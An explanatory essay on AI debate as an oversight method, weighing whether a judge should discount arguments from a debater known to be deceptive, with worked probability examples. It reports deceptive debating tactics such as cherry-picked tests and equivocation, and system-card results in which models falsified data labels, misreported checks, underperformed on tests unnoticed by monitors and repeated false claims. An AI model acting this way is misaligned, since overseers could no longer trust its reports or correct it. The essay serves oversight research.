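# Discounting Arguments by Their Source in AI Debate

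## How AI debate works and what a judge may know about the debaters

In AI debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which side is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to grade unaided. Debate is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors.

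An AI debater may have what researchers call a misaligned disposition, meaning a tendency to deceive or to pursue aims its developers never intended. A judge who knows this about a debater has to decide whether to practice source discounting, which means giving an argument less weight because of what one knows about its maker. Whether a judge should do so depends a good deal on how the debate works and what kind of knowledge the judge has.

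### The game

In the simplest version of AI debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer (they may give the same one). They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick whichever debater "said the most useful true thing".

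"AI Safety via Debate" uses the running example of a question about where to go on holiday. Debater A answers Alaska and debater B answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so B is ahead. A points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. B replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge, who knew nothing about passports at the start, has now learned the one fact that matters. The debaters follow a single line of attack and reply instead of listing everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali, which keeps the debate short. A debater that changes its answer partway through, for example to Hawaii, loses.

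AI debate relies on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly.

The judge is weaker than the debaters because a judge who could answer the question alone would not need the debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro debate abstract logic puzzles with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Working alone, the debater solved 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge 12.5%. Other experimenters create the gap by hiding information from the judge. Irving and colleagues showed a handwritten digit to two debating programs, one honest and one lying, which took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge, a small image classifier.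 Neither debater could fake a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images.

A weak judge can settle a question it could not answer alone. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below 1,024. The true count is 172, but debater A claims 173. The rules require A to state how many of these primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The two figures must add up to 173, so at least one is false, and debater B points to a false one. A then divides the count for that half in the same way. After ten divisions the dispute is about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Before that, the judge only has to check that each pair of figures adds up. The judge never needs to know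 whether A is honest.

Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who reads one unopposed answer can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies them. With one reply allowed, A wins if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, which means that A has some statement x for which the judge H decides question q in A's favour whatever reply y the opponent gives. With many turns and perfect play, the same judge can settle everything in the much broader class PSPACE, which includes working out perfect play in games of limited length. They offer this as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach PSPACE. Some questions also cannot be reduced to anything the judge can check. They note, for example, that debating whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the coin stays hidden.

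The two debaters are usually copies of one model, which makes them evenly matched. If one were much stronger, it could tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Using copies also lets a model train against itself, as Go programs have done, so its opponent improves as it does. But both copies have the same tendency to deceive, so the judge cannot use knowledge of the model's general character to decide which one to doubt.

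Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a judge hears from only one debater. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had a judge question a single expert about a story that only the expert had read. The expert argued for one of two answers, assigned at random, so it was wrong half the time. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If raters cannot tell true from false, the model will learn to sound truthful whether or not it is. With people in every role, judges got 84% of answers right after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Elasky and colleagues used a gentler form, open consultancy, in which the model argues for an answer it produced itself, because making a consultant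 defend an answer it would reject makes debate look better by comparison. In both forms, the judge has only the consultant's argument and whatever is known about the consultant.

### Two uses for a verdict

A judge's verdict can be used to train a model or to answer a reader's question. Writers on debate mostly have training in mind. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) describes debaters whose reward depends on the judge's confidence. If the judge ends up 75% sure of A's answer, A gets a small positive reward and B a small negative one. Over many debates, the model learns which sorts of argument win. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the model can state its answer without a debate.

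When debate is used for training, a single wrong verdict does little damage, but repeated errors in the same direction do a lot. Elasky and colleagues observe that accepting a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sketches an argument that an AI research agent trained through debate would not sabotage its own company's work. The argument requires that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies it is mostly honest, that it stays honest once at work, and that the setting it works in can absorb some errors. Whether debate training makes models less deceptive is still unsettled. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies debate as a remedy for models that score well in ways their trainers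 did not want, but leaves its effect on scheming and deception to future work.

The other way to use debate is to run a single debate and read it. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that a single debate gives no particular reason to believe its winner. A transcript that one side seems to have won is evidence for that side's answer only if the other side played reasonably and raised the criticisms that mattered. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters have some freedom to choose which true claims to present and how to order and frame them, and that a model could use this freedom to serve a hidden aim even when the judge reaches the right answer.

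A reader who discounts a distrusted debater's arguments changes only their own belief, but a judge who does so during training also changes what the next version of the debater learns to do.

### What a judge may know about a debater

Suppose two debaters are arguing about a short function that takes a list of numbers and returns their average. Debater A argues that the function is fit for release and says, "I ran 1,000 tests and none failed." Debater B argues that it is not and says, "This function divides by zero on an empty list." The judge may also know something about the debaters beyond what they say here.

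The judge may know how each debater got its side. If a coin toss made A the defender, as in the experiments of Michael and colleagues, then A's defence isn't evidence that the code works, since A would have defended broken code too. Irving and colleagues' original game lets the debaters choose their answers, and both may choose the same one. Elasky and colleagues also let the critic decide whether to agree with the first model's answer. When B is free to choose, its objection gives the judge some evidence even before B gives a reason.

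The judge may also know how each debater behaved earlier in the same debate. Suppose A claimed in the first round that the function had run without trouble for years, and B produced a record showing that someone wrote it last week. This is the only kind of knowledge that always distinguishes two copies of a model, because only A told that lie. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge punish misleading behaviour that an opponent exposes, even when the outcome then doesn't answer the original question.

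The judge may also know a debater's record from earlier debates, tests or ordinary work. A debater's general disposition can't be observed directly, so the judge infers it from this record. Organisers sometimes withhold some of this information. Michael and colleagues hid the participants' identities until the debate was over. They also held back each speech until both debaters had submitted theirs, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed who was lying.

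Most of what people know about a model's disposition comes from tests. Developers and outside evaluators put the model in situations where deception would help it and count how often it deceives. The developer publishes the results in a system card, a safety document released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test that closely fits debater A's case. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to tempt a model into misreporting its work and counted the misleading final messages, including those that reported checks the model had never made. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misled four times as often as Astra. The outside evaluator Apollo Research gave both models a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs where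 the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. When questioned afterwards, it sometimes repeated a false claim to a human or held back a correction.

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of bad behavior, such as 17 in 10,000, were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. The testing period was short, and Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform on a test without its monitors noticing. The high rates need care too, because OpenAI chose its coding tasks to bring out dishonesty and does not expect the same rate in ordinary use. None of these tests was a debate, where a model is rewarded for persuading someone, so a judge who applies the figures to a debate is guessing, perhaps sensibly,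 about how the model will behave there. A model's record is also an unreliable guide to its next version, since on the same task the newer model falsified labels about 200 times less often than the older one.

### Inherent and contextual value

The judge can check B's claim about the function in a few seconds by running it on an empty list and watching it crash. It will crash however deceptive B is. But the judge saw no tests, so A's claim about the 1,000 tests is testimony, a statement the judge can accept only on the speaker's word.

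The *inherent value* of an argument is the support that the judge can establish by checking it, whoever made it. B's claim has plenty, and A's has none as it stands. The *contextual value* of an argument is what the judge learns from the fact that this debater, with these aims and facing this opponent, chose to make it. A's claim has some contextual value if A rarely reports tests it did not run, and almost none if A would say the same about any code. B's claim also has contextual value, because B had every incentive to find the worst fault in the function and chose the empty list. If B is competent and trying, a judge might take that choice as a hint that nothing worse is wrong. How much a judge can infer from an opponent's silence is a harder question, and the answer depends on the rules.

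The line between the two values can shift. If A hands over the test script, the judge can check A's testimony by rerunning it. Bowman wants debaters to back factual claims with this sort of evidence, including code that the judge can run, and the debaters in Michael and colleagues' study could insert quotations that the software certified as verbatim. But to a judge who cannot run code, B's remark about the empty list is testimony like any other. Inherent value therefore depends on the judge's skill and time, and a judge who has the skill may still not use it. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where judges treated a critic's objection as something to verify.

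Checking a debater's evidence also settles less than it may seem to. B's demonstration proves that the function crashes on an empty list, but whether the function is unfit for release depends on whether anyone will ever give it one, which the demonstration doesn't show. A's 1,000 tests may all be real, but they may have used only lists with numbers in them. They would then be filtered evidence, which is true but selected to support one side. A judge who reran the tests without looking at what they covered would confirm A's statement and still be misled.

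The two names are only for convenience. The nearest published distinction comes from the psychology of argument, where Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, separate a message from the person who delivers it. They accept that an argument should sometimes "stand on its own", but say that medical advice from a doctor should be treated differently from medical advice on an anonymous blog. They measure an argument's force by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. For A's report of 1,000 clean tests, the ratio depends on how often A would make the report when it was false. If A would be equally likely to make the report whether it was true or false, the ratio is one and the judge learns nothing from it. Hahn and colleagues combine the message and the source in a single ratio, which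 is simple when the judge has only a report but less so when the judge can check the claim directly.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), an essay on how language models rate an argument when the name attached to it changes, notes that the same model recommended judging arguments on their intrinsic merits in one conversation and taking the source into account in another.

A judge who knows that a debater tends to deceive can respond in three ways. The judge can ignore the source and weigh only the argument, because a program's crash on an empty list is real no matter who reports it. The judge can discount the argument because of its source, since a report of 1,000 clean tests is only as reliable as the debater making it. Or the judge can rely on the rules of the debate instead of suspicion, expecting the opponent to expose false claims because it gains by doing so.

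## The case for weighing the argument and ignoring who made it

The classic defence of ignoring the source comes from outside AI debate, in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk. In it, a man named Arthur hears four surprising claims. The first two are equally odd claims about rocks, made without any argument. Arthur thinks the one from Barry, a famous geologist, is 90% likely to be true, and gives 10% to the one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. The other two claims come with arguments. David backs a strange claim about physics with a detailed explanation and references, and Arthur gives it 90%. Ernie's claim is just as strange, but his argument relies on several leaps of faith, and Arthur gives it 10%.

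So far, who the speaker is and what the speaker argues seem to count equally. Arthur then asks for the missing information. Barry and Charles give equally good technical cases in full, and their references check out. David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, whether both are physicists or both are clowns. Barry now has at most a slight advantage over Charles, while David is still far ahead of Ernie. Yudkowsky concludes that a speaker's authority adds very little once you know the full argument, but the argument is still worth hearing when you already know the speaker's authority.

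He attaches two conditions. Arthur must be able to follow the technical arguments, since otherwise they are "just impressive noises". Arthur must also believe the argument he heard is the best the speaker could give, including every step and piece of support the speaker relied on.

### Screening off

Probability theorists call this effect screening off. Yudkowsky gives the example of a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs the pavement is 90% likely to be slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night doesn't change that, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

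Arguments and experts form a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and a person who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign. If H is the claim, A the argument and S the source, then

P(H given A and S) = P(H given A)

The equation holds when the judge knows A completely and S bears on H only through A. Yudkowsky's companion post *Hug the Query* argues more generally that the fewer inferences separate a piece of evidence from the question, the more other evidence it screens off.

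Yudkowsky does not apply any of this to AI debaters, so the following application to the list-averaging function is an extension of his essay, and its numbers are invented. Let H be the claim that the function crashes on an empty list, and suppose the judge starts at 50%. Debater B asserts H. Call the chance that B would assert it if it were true *s*, and the chance that B would assert it if it were false *t*. If the judge has only B's word, then

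P(H given B's word) = 0.5*s* / (0.5*s* + 0.5*t*) = *s* / (*s* + *t*)

An honest but fallible B might assert H 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Its assertion raises the judge's credence in H from 50% to 90%. If B would assert H either way, *s* equals *t* and the judge stays at 50%. A judge who has only testimony to go on therefore has good reason to consider who is speaking. People seem to reason roughly this way. In two experiments, Hahn and colleagues found that the content of an argument and the reliability of its source multiply, so a strong message from a worthless source carries little weight.

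Now suppose the judge runs the function on an empty list and it crashes. The crash was certain if H is true and impossible if H is false, so the sum becomes

P(H given B's word and the crash) = (0.5 × 1 × *s*) / (0.5 × 1 × *s* + 0.5 × 0 × *t*) = 1

The *s* cancels and the *t* drops out, so the judge ends at 100% whether B is honest or deceptive, at least if the judge can be trusted to recognise a crash. Before the run, B's honesty made a difference of forty percentage points.

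The case for ignoring the source looks even stronger when a coin toss assigns the sides. Yudkowsky's chain ends with an expert who believes the claim because of the arguments. An assigned side doesn't show what the debater believes, so the judge may as well evaluate the debater's arguments directly.

### The genetic and ad hominem fallacies

A judge who saw a crash but still doubted it because a deceptive model had predicted it would be committing the genetic fallacy, the mistake of arguing that a belief must be wrong because of where it came from. Most scholars who study fallacies use the word "fallacy" for deceptively bad arguments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*.

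The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) gives this as the standard example of an origin that no longer matters, because experiments have since established the ring so firmly that we could accept it even if the idea had come from a fraudulent spiritualist. The fallacy is to treat what first caused a belief as if it settled whether the evidence now known, taken together, supports it.

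Yudkowsky thinks origins are sometimes relevant. People who trusted a chess move from the computer Deep Blue did so because they knew how its program searched for moves, though they could not do that search themselves. Where clear evidence is lacking, he says, one should distrust people with untrustworthy motives "if they cannot present arguments independent of their own authority". This advice suits AI debate well because a judge following it would be suspicious of a deceptive debater's bare assertions but still consider its checkable arguments. He also warns against believing the opposite of whatever a bad source says, since a bad source isn't wrong about everything.

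Discounting an argument because of its source is closely related to the ad hominem fallacy, which Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, defines as making an irrelevant personal attack on an opponent instead of addressing the opponent's argument. Under this definition, whether a personal attack is fallacious depends on whether it is relevant. According to the Fallacy Files, a reference site on bad reasoning, a celebrity's endorsement loses value, often all of it, when the celebrity is paid, because the endorsement is only testimony, but an argument is no weaker when the arguer stands to gain. The philosopher Douglas Walton, whose book on the subject Scientific American reviewed, likewise holds that attacks on character are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when the person's character bears on the point at issue.

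In the function example, it is fair to question A's honesty when it reports 1,000 clean tests, but questioning B's honesty doesn't answer the point about the empty list.

Discounting an argument because of its source is most clearly a mistake when the argument is a mathematical proof. Suppose a model with a record of deception produces a proof, and a competent judge checks every step, accepts every premise and finds no gap. To reject the result because of its author, the judge would have to accept the premises and the reasoning but doubt the conclusion anyway. The model's record might be a good reason to check the proof twice, but it only affects how carefully the judge should check. Once the judge has checked, the record gives no further reason to doubt the result.

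### Reasons special to debate

*Debate update*, a 2020 report on experiments at OpenAI, describes the goal of the research as finding a way to learn anything that a model knows. A deceptive model may know as much as an honest one. It may also have a reason to tell the truth, because in a zero-sum debate a true objection wins if the judge can check it. A judge who ignores everything a deceptive model says misses its true objections.

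Some evidence suggests that misaligned models can give useful answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind prompted models to be misaligned, then trained them on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Accuracy still rose, and it peaked higher when a critic argued against each solution than when the judge saw only the solution. The result is encouraging, but misalignment from a prompt is shallow, and training may remove it more easily than an aim the model acquired on its own. Final answers in mathematics are also unusually easy to grade.

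Sincerity is also a poor guide to quality. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compared arguments that models made for positions they already held with arguments they made against those positions. The models were more persuasive when they agreed with their side, but in pairwise comparisons, the arguments that went against their beliefs tended to be rated higher in quality. On that evidence, a judge who marked down insincere arguments would often mark down the better ones. The researchers drew a different lesson, that telling judges about the link between belief and persuasiveness might improve their verdicts.

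Arguing about a debater's character could also displace the question being debated, since a short debate has room for only one line of argument. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2019), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate tricky physics problems, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The dishonest debaters were good at evading questions. When one was asked whether melting ice would still leave the water level unchanged if its density varied, they claimed not to understand and asked a question of their own. Barnes and colleagues responded with a format in which each round narrows to a single disputed claim and the final round decides the whole debate.

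They did not study attacks on character, but a cornered debater could probably also escape by changing the subject to the opponent's past lies, and this would be effective. Yap argues that unconscious bias can make an ad hominem attack seem to work even on people who recognise that it is irrelevant, so telling judges to disregard such attacks may not be enough. Attacks on general character also would not help a judge choose between two copies of the same model.

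Training would probably make this worse. In the DeepMind experiments, critics with no word limit wrote longer and longer critiques until they won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. If a judge favoured accusations, a debater trained on its verdicts would presumably learn to make them.

Barnes and colleagues told judges that exactly one of the two debaters was trying to be helpful and truthful, and the judges had to work out which one from the debate itself. These instructions fit the case for ignoring the source fairly well.

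### How often a judge knows the whole argument

This case depends on the judge knowing the argument fully, and the main objection is that judges seldom do. Yudkowsky concedes much of this, writing that in practice nobody can completely eliminate reliance on authority. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence a lesser authority considered doesn't make up for the evidence that authority missed. Judging a step in an argument may also take intuition that comes only with decades of experience. He would give a claim about probability slightly more credence from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from himself, but he insists that a strong argument easily overcomes this advantage. He writes that "algebra trumps authority" and gives the example of a small error he found in one of Jaynes's books.

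Some readers of Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* thought he had conceded too little. One commenter complained that the asymmetry was an assumption, and that by rearranging a few words he could argue just as well that authority screens off evidence. Another replied that experts often change their minds because of evidence, while evidence never changes because of what experts think. That seems to answer the complaint and supports the order of Yudkowsky's chain, but it doesn't show that anyone but the expert has the whole argument.

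Another reader noted that Yudkowsky uses "argument" for two things, the reasons that convinced the expert and the reasons the expert gives to others, and that these always differ a little. With a debater they may differ a lot, since it chooses which reasons to give in order to win and can leave out those that hurt its case. A different reader described a student who goes through a proof line by line and finds nothing wrong. A mathematician then glances at it and calls it invalid. Most people would side with the mathematician. The student has read the whole argument but still doesn't know it in Yudkowsky's sense, and may have no way of telling.

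Yudkowsky agreed with an early commenter that people rarely present a full technical case to a qualified audience, but replied that people who can partly evaluate an argument still tend to rely too much on authority. Seventeen years later, a reader took the opposite view, that popular cranks now beat experts in debates before audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical points. The reader noted that a single flaw can ruin an argument and that a partial check may well miss it. Neither Yudkowsky nor the reader offered measurements, but the later comment comes uncomfortably close to describing AI debate, in which a weak judge hears two strong debaters.

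One commenter proposed that the source of an argument can matter even when the argument is a valid formal proof. Suppose an agent takes an action as soon as it sees a proof that the action leads to a better result than the alternative. In formal logic, "if the agent takes the alternative, disaster follows" counts as true whenever the agent doesn't take the alternative. Whoever supplies the proofs may therefore be able to steer the agent towards either action, because the agent makes the proof's claim true by obeying it, so it matters a great deal who chose the proof. The commenter was unsure whether the problem extends to everyday reasoning. It shouldn't affect someone judging whether the averaging function crashes, because their verdict doesn't change whether it does.

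Debate offers a partial reply to the objection, because the judge may need to understand only the last step in dispute, as with the count of primes. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters agree on three statements: that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree on whether the free functor is unique. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can see that this follows from the three statements. But the judge has checked only the inference, and accepted the statements only because both debaters did. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and they asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

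The 2019 experiments suggest that a debater can make a bad argument that judges fail to see through. In the early free-form debates, Barnes and colleagues found that even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a large bubble inside an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that does not make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill, but there is no such increase. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step was under attack, so a judge could read the whole argument and still not know which meaning was intended. The later *Debate update* describes a harder version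 of the problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

More recent results point the same way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates on scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew. They chose the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each debater, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, had three turns of at most 100 words. The share of judges who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing a single adviser produced no improvement. Yet more than four in ten judges still chose the false statement after reading a case for the true one, so they had not taken from it the full argument that Yudkowsky's equation requires.

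## The case for discounting a known deceiver

Yudkowsky's equation assumes that the judge has the whole argument, but a debater that wants to win has no reason to supply the parts that hurt its case. Such a debater can mislead by choosing what to show, even if it never says anything false, so people who favour source discounting would discount even evidence that the judge has verified.

### True statements, carefully chosen

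Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a salesman, the "clever arguer", who wants to sell you a box that may or may not contain a diamond. You can't examine the box yourself. The law forbids the salesman to say anything false but lets him leave out whatever he likes, so he mentions only the signs that favour a diamond. One is a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If you raise your estimate for each sign as much as you would if you had found it yourself, a salesman with enough signs to choose from can convince you that the box holds a diamond whether or not it does.

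Yudkowsky's solution starts with a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so a listener who counts only these three flips moves from even odds to 8 to 1, an 89% chance. That is correct if the speaker chose those three flips before seeing any results. But if the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails. Each tail halves the odds, so the chance that the coin favours heads drops to about 6%. Yudkowsky leaves out this arithmetic and says only that the answer could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

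In the Monty Hall problem, too, the meaning of the evidence depends on the habits of the person who reveals it. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000. The host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers door 3 instead. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, the contestant should switch. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching loses.

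Yudkowsky concludes that a listener should update on the fact that a speaker who chooses what to say in a certain way reported a certain fact, not on the reported fact alone. This information about the speaker's choice has contextual value, which, with a known deceiver, can outweigh everything the judge confirms by checking.

### Three passed tests out of ten

The averaging function shows how large the effect can be. Suppose, using invented figures, that correct code passes any one test with probability 0.95 (tests sometimes fail for unrelated reasons), faulty code passes with probability 0.6, and the tests are independent. The judge starts with a 50% credence that the code is correct. Debater A, who wants the judge to accept the code, shows three tests that the function passed. The judge reruns all three and they pass.

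If the three tests were a random sample, the likelihood ratio is

(0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.857 / 0.216 ≈ 4

and the judge should move from 50% to 80%.

Now suppose A ran ten tests and picked three that passed. A can do this whenever at least three of the ten pass. With correct code that is virtually certain. With faulty code it is still very likely, with a probability of about 0.988, because A comes up short only when eight or more tests fail. The ratio is now

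1 / 0.988 ≈ 1.01

and the judge should move from 50% to about 50.3%. The judge has confirmed every piece of evidence A offered and has learned almost nothing about the code. If the hidden results were three passes and four failures, the full record would put the chance that the code is correct below half a percent.

A judge usually won't know whether A chose which test results to show, so A's record matters. Suppose an honest A runs three tests and reports whatever happens, while a dishonest A runs ten and shows three passes. If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that A is dishonest, three passes should leave the judge about 75% confident in A's claim. If the judge thinks the chance is 50%, that confidence should be 61%. Two judges could therefore rerun the same tests, see the same results and reasonably end up more than ten points apart because they have heard different things about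 A.

This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim that argument screens off authority, because his condition isn't met. A's honesty still bears on the code through the seven tests A never mentioned. If the judge chose the tests, A's honesty would stop mattering. It would matter much less if an opponent could name the missing seven, though whether an opponent could do so depends on the rules of the debate.

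One commenter in an online argument about AI-written essays drew a similar distinction for ordinary reading. An essay set in Comic Sans looks unserious, but once you have read it, the typeface gives you no further reason to doubt it. But even after reading a paper with the usual care, you should trust it less if its author is known to have faked data than if someone else had written the same paper, because the usual care doesn't include checking that the data exist.

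### Why a liar's forecast is not a starting point

So far, the judge has discounted A's evidence by working out how A might have chosen it. Dan Davies, a blogger who had been to business school, recommended a blunter approach in a 2004 post explaining how he had correctly predicted that the Iraq War would go badly. Roblog's *Dan Davies's one-minute MBA* (2023) summarises the post as three lessons: good ideas do not need lots of lies told about them; "fibbers' forecasts are worthless"; and people who fail to audit their pundits and politicians, and give known liars the benefit of the doubt, get the bad results they deserve.

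Davies thinks people who suspect a forecast of being too optimistic should discard it entirely rather than adjust it downward, as most do. Suppose a contractor with a history of lying quotes £10 million for a bridge, and a cautious client adds 20% to be safe. That would be sensible if the contractor always understated the true cost by the same percentage. But if the contractor quotes whatever figure will win the job, the quote would have been £10 million whether the bridge was going to cost £12 million or £40 million. The client's £12 million estimate is then based on a number unrelated to the bridge's true cost, and the client would do better to find out what similar bridges cost.

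Davies's rule is exactly right for a speaker who would make the same forecast whether or not it was true, but it loses some information when the speaker lies only some of the time. The rule is still attractive because a client who tries to use that information has to guess how often the contractor lies and by how much, and the contractor has a strong incentive to make those guesses wrong.

Davies's point about good ideas goes further than discounting, because it implies that lies are evidence against whatever the liar is defending. This could hold in AI debate even when a coin toss assigns the sides. A debater defending the right answer has true arguments to use, so it should need to lie less often. If debaters lied in 10% of debates when defending the right answer and 40% when defending the wrong one, a judge who gave debater A's answer a 50% chance of being right should lower that to 20%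 after catching A in a lie. Nobody knows the real rates, and if debaters lied equally often on both sides, a lie would not be evidence about which answer is right.

At least one AI safety writer has applied Davies's rule to AI models with a record of deception. This version covers proposals (should this party be allowed to run this project?) and claims of fact that the listener can't verify. It doesn't cover abstract arguments, since taking an argument seriously whoever made it is usually a good habit. Under this version, a clean record doesn't prove honesty, since a model might tell the truth for a long time to build trust.

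The study of fallacies supports the exemption for arguments. A note in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that doubting a claim someone makes on their own say-so is "a response to a statement, not to an argument".

The three passed tests are harder to classify than A's bare report of 1,000, because the judge can verify each one. But by showing only those three, A implies that they are typical of how the function behaves, and the judge has only A's word for that. A judge following Davies would accept that the three tests passed but not that they are typical, and so would reach roughly the same answer as the calculation, just above 50%.

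The exemption also covers less of a debate than it might seem to. A deceptive debater can reason correctly from true premises and still leave out a premise that would have changed the conclusion. A proof is safe from this because adding a true premise can't make a valid proof invalid. But "the function passed these tests, so it is probably fit for release" isn't a proof, and a failed test that the debater left out could undermine it.

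### Witnesses and counsel

Courts have dealt with people who may be lying for much longer than AI researchers have, and they treat a speaker's honesty differently depending on the speaker's job. In US federal trials, the *Federal Rules of Evidence* let a lawyer call people to testify that a witness has a reputation for lying, or that they consider the witness untruthful (Rule 608). The other side may bring in evidence of the witness's honesty only after such an attack. A lawyer generally can't introduce outside evidence of particular past lies, but the court may let the lawyer ask the witness about them. Convictions are an exception. If proving the crime required proving a dishonest act or a false statement, the court must let the jury hear about the conviction, however minor the punishment (Rule 609). The test for admitting a conviction becomes much stricter after ten years.

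The law is more cautious about evidence of past wrongdoing that didn't involve lying. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended making it harder to use convictions for such crimes against a defendant who testifies, because many courts had been admitting convictions that were inflammatory or resembled the crime on trial. The proposal leaves the treatment of convictions for dishonesty unchanged. A judge in AI debate might similarly discount a model's test reports because it has a habit of misreporting its tests, but not because it once wrote something offensive.

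Jurors decide how much a witness's past lies should count against the testimony. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, publishes model instructions for trial judges to read to jurors. Instruction *2.10 Impeachment Evidence* says jurors may consider that a witness once lied under oath when deciding whether to believe the witness and how much weight to give the testimony, "and for no other purpose". Instruction *1.7 Credibility of Witnesses* adds that they may believe all, part or none of what a witness says, and may take into account the witness's bias or interest in the outcome.

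Courts treat lawyers differently. According to the Ninth Circuit's *1.10 What is Not Evidence*, last updated in August 2026, lawyers' opening and closing arguments are meant to help jurors interpret the evidence but aren't evidence themselves. Jurors who remember the facts differently from the lawyers should rely on their own memory. A lawyer's reputation for honesty hardly matters under this rule, because jurors aren't supposed to take anything on the lawyer's word.

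An AI debater acts as both witness and counsel. A gives testimony when it reports 1,000 tests, while B acts as counsel when it points out the empty list, which the judge can examine. In many debates, the only evidence is what the debaters say, so a judge who treated both purely as counsel would have none. This is one reason that Michael and colleagues' certified quotations were useful.

The comparison has another weak point. Cross-examination is the usual protection against unreliable statements, but the committee noted, while working on a proposed rule for evidence produced by AI, that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. It had in mind tools such as a program that compares two works of art, and it has held the rule back for further study. An AI debater is more like a witness because it can answer questions. But a deceptive model's answers may not help much, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes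 repeated a false claim when Apollo questioned it.

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, English courts applied a rule close to Davies's. Under the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"), a witness who had lied in testimony had to be presumed unreliable. In 1809 Lord Ellenborough rejected this strict version, reasoning that someone who has lied under oath once may still take an oath seriously later. Many courts now let jurors draw the inference but do not require it. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore thought the maxim worthless because it was either untrue or gave jurors a permission they already had. The American judge Richard Posner objected that honest witnesses make mistakes and exaggerate all the time, so few trials would reach a verdict if every slip discredited a whole testimony. He allowed, though, that some slips show that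 the witness is a liar.

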